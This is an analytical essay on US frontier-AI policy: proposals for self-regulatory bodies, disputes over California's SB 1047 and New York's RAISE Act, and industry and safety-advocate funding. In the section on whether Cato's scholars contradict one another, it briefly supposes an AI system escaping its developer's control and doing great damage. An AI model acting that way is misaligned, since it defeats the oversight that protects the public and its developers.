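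Some AI companies and legislators want to deal with these risks through a self-regulatory organization, a private industry body that writes and enforces rules under government supervision. Their example is FINRA, which does this for US securities brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An AI version could accredit experts to test frontier models before release and monitor them afterwards, while a federal agency would make the final decision on whether to block a model. The idea appeals to supporters because private experts can update their tests about as fast as the technology changes.

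Frazier doubts that this arrangement would last. In 1934 Congress left the stock exchanges to govern themselves, and an early SEC chairman, William O. Douglas, compared the government's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door. Self-regulation had gaps, so in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over the exchanges' rules and disciplinary decisions. The Constitution also generally bars Congress from giving private parties coercive power without government supervision. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. A single AI body with the power to keep a company's product off the market would face the same problem. Close federal supervision would make it lawful, but would also bring back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

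He proposes splitting the job among several private bodies chartered by Congress, each specializing in one risk and answering to an agency that already works on it. The one for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing center, would define which models count as frontier models and set a minimum standard for the tests. Private experts would do the testing and auditing, but a decision to suspend a release or exclude a developer would need a federal agency's backing and be subject to fixed deadlines and court review.

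Frazier lists loss of control among the real risks, but his plan is poorly suited to it. No existing agency regulates it the way health officials deal with pathogens, and he does not assign it to one. CAISI is the obvious candidate, but he makes it responsible only for the thresholds and the minimum standard. Frazier also hopes that a model built for one purpose could skip irrelevant tests, but a general-purpose frontier model would fall under nearly all the bodies. Its developer could end up dealing with more regulators than under a single agency. Frazier himself warns that developers might shop around for the most lenient body.

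Dean Ball, a former Mercatus scholar who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, has proposed a voluntary version. Under his plan, the government would authorize and oversee private bodies that certify frontier developers. A developer that joined would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Because joining is optional, the plan avoids much of the constitutional problems that Frazier describes. But the protection weakens the right to sue after harm is done, which is the remedy that permissionless innovation relies on.

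Thierer has been more reluctant to create new institutions, and in testimony to the House Energy and Commerce Committee he argued, as he usually does, that existing law already applies to AI. In September 2026 he and an R Street colleague, Nicholas Thielman, criticized a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). The bill would pause AI development, create a cabinet-level AI department and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. They also see a contradiction in Sanders's plans, since he wants to fund public programs from the profits of an industry that the bill would shrink. But the bill is so extreme that their rejection of it is little evidence of how they would judge a plan like Frazier's.

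### Whether Cato's scholars contradict one another

A month after Frazier called loss-of-control risks real, Huddleston published her post denying that AI is about to end the world. The two claims are compatible, because an AI system can escape its developer's control and do great damage without killing everyone, and Frazier never predicted extinction. In February he had complained that legislators were "captivated by reports that AI will become effectively ungovernable by 2027". His emphasis had changed by August, and the incidents he cites are a likely reason.

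Their remedies are harder to reconcile. Huddleston's June article called for letting entrepreneurs use general-purpose technology freely and responding narrowly to "specific applications", though it allowed that cybersecurity might need targeted rules. Frazier's evaluators would test the models themselves, before they had any applications, and a federal agency could then stop a release. This comes close to the pre-approval that Londoño had called "ultimately an undesirable approach" less than four weeks earlier. Frazier's next post, *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI* (2026), is also more cautious. It would tailor new governance to clear market failures affecting AI adoption and research, or to cases where legal uncertainty prevents important development. By that standard, the main reason to act is that AI is advancing or spreading too slowly. Loss of control would qualify only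 indirectly, for example if fear of it kept customers away.

Londoño's position is between the two. In October 2026 the White House and several leading AI companies released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary document meant to lead to a standard for self-regulation. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called it "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. He had criticized the White House's testing framework much more harshly, which was also nominally voluntary but secret. A week later Londoño (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warned that the government's power to punish AI companies "faces few clear limits," which puts protected speech at risk.

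One would expect such disagreement if Cato's scholars write independently, as the institute says they do. It also means that no single post can be taken as Cato's view of frontier AI. All three scholars agree that Congress should write the rules, but not on what a law should require of a developer before it releases a model.

The midterm elections of November 2026 made that question more urgent by giving Democrats control of both chambers of Congress. Thierer was pessimistic in the R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), predicting investigations and subpoenas instead of a comprehensive federal law, while the states added rules on chatbots, deepfakes, algorithmic pricing and robots. Nine days later, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*, Londoño (2026) thought a bargain was possible. He argued that members of the new Congress want "heavy-handed"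 regulation, but any bill has to survive the veto of a president who prefers a light touch, so the result could be a modest law that addresses "core concerns". His forecast requires Democrats to prefer a modest federal law to none. If that law also has to override state law, as Londoño insisted in October, Democrats would be giving up state rules that Thierer expects to keep growing without any action by Congress.

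## How AI safety advocates describe the network, and the replies

AI safety advocates, the people and groups who want measures against severe harm from advanced AI, seldom mention Cato. They write mostly about super PACs, venture capital investors and a few authors, such as Thierer, Frazier and Dean Ball. Some accuse the opponents of safety laws of serving industry money or misstating what the bills do. Others accept that the opponents argue in good faith but fault them for having no workable alternative. The charge that the network is an arm of the Koch political operation comes mainly from climate and watchdog groups.

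### Industry money

A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but must name its donors. The best-known AI super PAC is Leading the Future, whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By April 2026 it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*.

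Transformer, a publication on AI politics whose editor once ran communications for the Centre for Effective Altruism, has examined this operation closely. Its late 2025 article *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* traced several of the operation's leaders to one Republican consulting firm, Targeted Victory. One was Nathan Leamer of Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with the super PAC. Another Transformer article, *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*, reported that Leamer also oversaw a $10 million advertising campaign for preemption.

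Leamer is the clearest link between this money and the free-market network. He signed both 2026 letters on preemption, and Leading the Future funds his group, so AI investors were paying for at least one member of the coalition behind the letters. That doesn't show that the investors paid for the other members, and Cato signed neither letter.

Other critics make the charge more broadly. In a February 2026 letter to the Senate against preemption, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its co-signers complained of an "unaccountable tech industry". A year earlier, Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues, a group of eight state legislators and the AI researcher Gary Marcus, described an article by Frazier and Thierer as "the Big Tech position" in *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*. The description was accurate in that OpenAI, Meta and Google were also asking Washington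 to limit state laws. But it doesn't explain why Frazier and Thierer hold the position, and Thierer has held similar views since long before those companies needed them.

Consumer and anti-monopoly groups use the same language but have different concerns. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a watchdog, attacked Leading the Future in April for "toxic money" and named investors, not think tanks. AI safety groups joined its appeal to Democrats to reject the super PAC's support, along with groups working on child safety and disability rights. Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Lambasts House Committee's Blank Check to Silicon Valley Oligarchs* objected to the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws mainly because it would protect harmful business models. Cato can also be useful to critics on the left. In 2026 AlterNet's *'Make users numb'* quoted Cato's criticism of the TRUMP AMERICA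 AI Act as "a kitchen sink of internet and AI regulation".

### The Koch operation

DeSmog, a climate news outlet, published the fullest version of the Koch charge. In *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show*, Dembicki (2025) cites policy papers and comments to federal agencies, and argues that Charles Koch's political groups promote AI partly because data centers need gas. Americans for Prosperity told the government in March 2025 that more than 800 state AI proposals were "couched in fear of the technology". It also asked for looser rules on energy supply. Dembicki notes that Mercatus has received millions of dollars from a Koch foundation. The article does not mention Cato.

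Koch does have a business interest in data centers. Wiener (2026) put the company's stake at $15 billion in *Koch Rides the Data Center Boom*, a report for the watchdog Center for Media and Democracy. But DeSmog mostly documents power plants and permits, which have little to do with whether developers should test frontier models for dangerous abilities.

The charge also fits some organizations much better than others. Americans for Prosperity is a Koch group by any definition. Mercatus has other donors, and DeSmog's *How a 'Pro-Climate' Charity Channelled Cash to a Koch-Funded Think Tank* reported an £830,000 donation to it through a London charity, Founders Pledge. Sludge's *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (2026) tied Leamer to the Koch network through his seat on the board of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which a third organization had traced to Koch money. This links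 Koch to one signature on a letter only very indirectly. Cato has the oldest Koch connection, but Koch sued for control of it and failed.

### What SB 1047 said

The charge of misstatement is easier to test, because anyone can compare what opponents wrote with the text of the bill. The most detailed exchange was in February 2024 between Ball and Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger whose long weekly AI news summaries are popular among safety advocates.

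The first draft of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and any others expected to perform about as well. Before training such a model, developers had to either certify, under penalty of perjury, that they could "reasonably exclude" hazardous capabilities, or take a series of precautions. Ball wrote in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, an issue of his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that the bill would apply the precautionary principle to all AI development and "effectively outlaw all new open ...", meaning models that anyone can download and modify.

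In *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, Mowshowitz accused Ball of raising a false alarm. At most three existing models met the bill's definition, none of them open, and the draft exempted models derived from existing ones. Mowshowitz read the bill as giving developers an "escape clause" that let them train a model first and certify it afterwards, rather than imposing a precautionary rule before training. He thought critics like Ball assumed the state would enforce every law to the letter, which no state does.

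Ball answered in Hyperdimensional's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* that the only practical way he knew to analyze a bill was to read it as written. He also worried about selective enforcement, because politics would influence whom officials chose to pursue. He added that he did not oppose all AI regulation and had argued for reporting requirements on frontier models.

The text supports Ball's claim about training. Before training began, a developer without a safety determination had to secure the model, build in a way to shut it down and follow official guidance. The developer could not start training if an unreasonable risk remained. Ball's first wording on open source was too broad, and he conceded that he should have written "new open-source foundation models", meaning the large models on which others build. But he was right that open models would catch up. DeepSeek's 2025 model would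 probably have met the draft's performance test, although the $100 million threshold in the final bill would have exempted it.

Mowshowitz had left out the perjury clause, and Ball exaggerated it. Ball wrote that a developer who was wrong about a model's safety would be guilty of a felony, then acknowledged in his rebuttal that perjury usually requires a knowing falsehood. In April, in a note included in Marginal Revolution's *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), he said developers would have to "guarantee" that their models were not hazardous, though the February draft had required only that they reasonably exclude the possibility. The blog's link to Ball's first article had brought that article much of its attention. Marginal Revolution is the blog of Tyler Cowen, a Mercatus economist and Cato adjunct scholar, and this connection is about as close as the dispute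 came to Cato.

Trade groups were less careful than Ball. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* claimed that developers would have to foresee "every conceivable negative outcome" or risk a perjury charge. NetChoice's *Flicking the Kill Switch on California's AI Leadership* complained that the bill mandated "kill switches" and held developers, "not criminals", liable for misuse. "Kill switch" was fair shorthand, and Communications of the ACM's *California's AI Act Vetoed* used it too. The liability claim was misleading because criminals would have remained liable under existing law. The Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li feared that nobody would build on an open model that its developer might have to shut down. But Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that amendments had limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer".

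Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and supported the bill, wrote an account of the campaign after the veto, drawing on anonymous sources who also supported the bill. He called Andreessen Horowitz's campaign "dishonest" but thought other opponents may have had more influence, including Nancy Pelosi and the investors Ron Conway, Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan. Conway had helped Governor Newsom survive a recall vote in 2021. Alexander noted that OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, which is strong evidence against the theory that big AI companies had designed it to keep out competitors. His explanation of the veto is partly guesswork, and he admits that he doesn't fully understand why Conway opposed the bill.

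### Good faith without an alternative

Peter Salib of the Institute for Law & AI was more generous to the opponents but raised a more serious objection in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (2025). He was puzzled that writers who accept the risk of an AI catastrophe, and agree that it calls for targeted laws, oppose each such law when a legislature takes it up. His examples were Frazier, Ball and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, whom he called "among the most incisive and intellectually honest thinkers" on the subject. He did not mention Cato.

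Frazier had opposed New York's RAISE Act. The version that Salib discussed would have required developers that spend at least $100 million on training to publish a safety protocol and take appropriate steps against unreasonable risks of disasters that kill more than 100 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Frazier objected that the fines might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones, that the state attorney general lacked resources, that words such as "appropriate" were vague, and that there might be too few auditors. Ball and Rozenshtein had made much the same objections to SB 1047, and added that one state's attitude to risk may not represent the country's.

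Salib answered that such objections apply to almost any law, since every statute has some vague terms and every fine hurts a small firm more than a large one. He argued that a bill should be compared on these points with its likely replacement, and he thought both bills did better. They exempted nearly all startups, barred private lawsuits, capped the penalties and let companies choose their own safeguards.

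He also thought it was too early for preemption. No state then had a law on catastrophic AI risk, and the first one would not create a patchwork. Other states could copy it if it was good, and Congress could still step in if they passed conflicting laws. But a ten-year ban on state laws, with no federal law in prospect, would leave the country without safety rules while AI was changing fastest. Gonzalez and colleagues likewise called one federal law versus many state laws a "false choice", because the alternative to state laws was no law.

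Thierer told Congress in 2025, as he usually does, that existing law already covers AI harms, but this answer does little to address a catastrophe that no court can undo. Frazier's 2026 plan for several supervised private bodies is a better answer, so the complaint that he offers no alternative is out of date. Salib's other condition, that Congress be likely to pass the better law, has still not been met.

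Events have mostly supported Salib on the patchwork of state laws. California and New York passed transparency and reporting laws for frontier developers in late 2025, and Illinois passed a similar law in 2026 that also requires outside audits. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law, according to articles reprinted by Encode, a youth-founded group that co-sponsored SB 1047. This evidence covers only laws on catastrophic risk. States have passed dozens of AI laws on other subjects, where conflict is more likely.

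Ball can also claim some credit for what states have done since the veto of SB 1047. He suggested breaking the bill into smaller parts, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency, and states have roughly followed that approach. A speaker quoted on Encode's press page was "grateful for critics of policy, the Dean Balls of the world". The two sides share some doubts about requiring approval before release. When the White House was considering this in 2026, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute warned that it would create "a false sense of security". Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, agreed that monitoring had to continue after release.

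### How the network describes safety advocates

The network often describes AI safety advocates in harsher terms than Salib uses. The March 2026 coalition letter that Independent Women published blamed "a fear-based narrative pushed by activists" for state AI bills. Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* criticized the "doomsayers" of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to give money and time. In From the New World's *Block SB 1047*, a critic of the bill called its co-sponsor, the Center for AI Safety, "an extremist organization".

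The main charge about money concerns Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the Horizon Institute's first group of technology fellows, some of whom worked in Senate offices. Open Philanthropy had also given the RAND Corporation more than $15 million that year. A RAND researcher had privately sent a plan for AI licensing to about 40 congressional staff.

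Open Philanthropy denied any financial motive, and RAND said donors cannot influence its findings. Horizon said it did not select fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk, but a 2022 document said the program would consider people who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophes. Most of the critics Politico quoted were not libertarians. Several were researchers who wanted Congress to regulate bias and misinformation and feared that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers.

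David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, went further in November 2025 and blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for public distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks's evidence was that 83 percent of people in China but only 39 percent of Americans think AI's benefits outweigh its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for that gap to measure the effect of donations. Also, most Americans worry about jobs and cheating rather than the extinction risks the donors emphasize.

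### What funding can show about an argument

Funding can explain how an argument reached Congress or voters, but it doesn't show whether the argument is right. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that wealthy people's belief in a risk "isn't an argument against it". A technology company's agreement with Cato isn't an argument against Cato either. Both sides held their views before most of the money arrived. Cato opposed telecommunications rules in the 1990s, and according to Alexander, effective altruists were worrying about runaway AI in 2010.

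Funding is better evidence of independence, and by that measure Cato compares well with some institutions that study AI risk. Corporations provide less than 3 percent of Cato's revenue, while Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy in 2023. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is on track to give away $2 billion across all its causes in 2026. The technology news site TNW pointed out that safety funding increasingly comes from fortunes made at the few AI companies whose products create the risk.

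Safety advocates also have their own election money. Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to three super PACs, had raised more than $80 million by June 2026, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticized the group for passing at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to super PACs, and noted that Leading the Future names all of its donors. Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reported that Transformer's parent organization takes money from Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, another safety group. Transformer's criticism of its own side is some evidence that this funding does not dictate what it publishes.

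Both camps spent heavily on a New York congressional primary in June 2026. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, and super PACs that favor regulation spent more than $18 million for him. Bores narrowly lost to a co-sponsor of the act. Spending on state lobbying is smaller. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) found that Encode and another safety group, the Secure AI Project, had spent nearly $50,000 in Nebraska in under three months. Encode had also given $10,000 to a Utah legislator days before he introduced a bill Encode supported. Both groups replied that they work with both parties. The timing of the Utah donation looks bad, but donors usually give to politicians who already agree with them. The same reasoning applies to Google's gifts to Cato.

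A funder's interests matter most when readers cannot check a claim themselves, such as a forecast of catastrophe or a claim about a company's private safety tests. They matter much less for a claim about what a bill requires. Anyone who reads the draft of SB 1047 can see Ball's and Mowshowitz's errors about it, regardless of who paid either of them.
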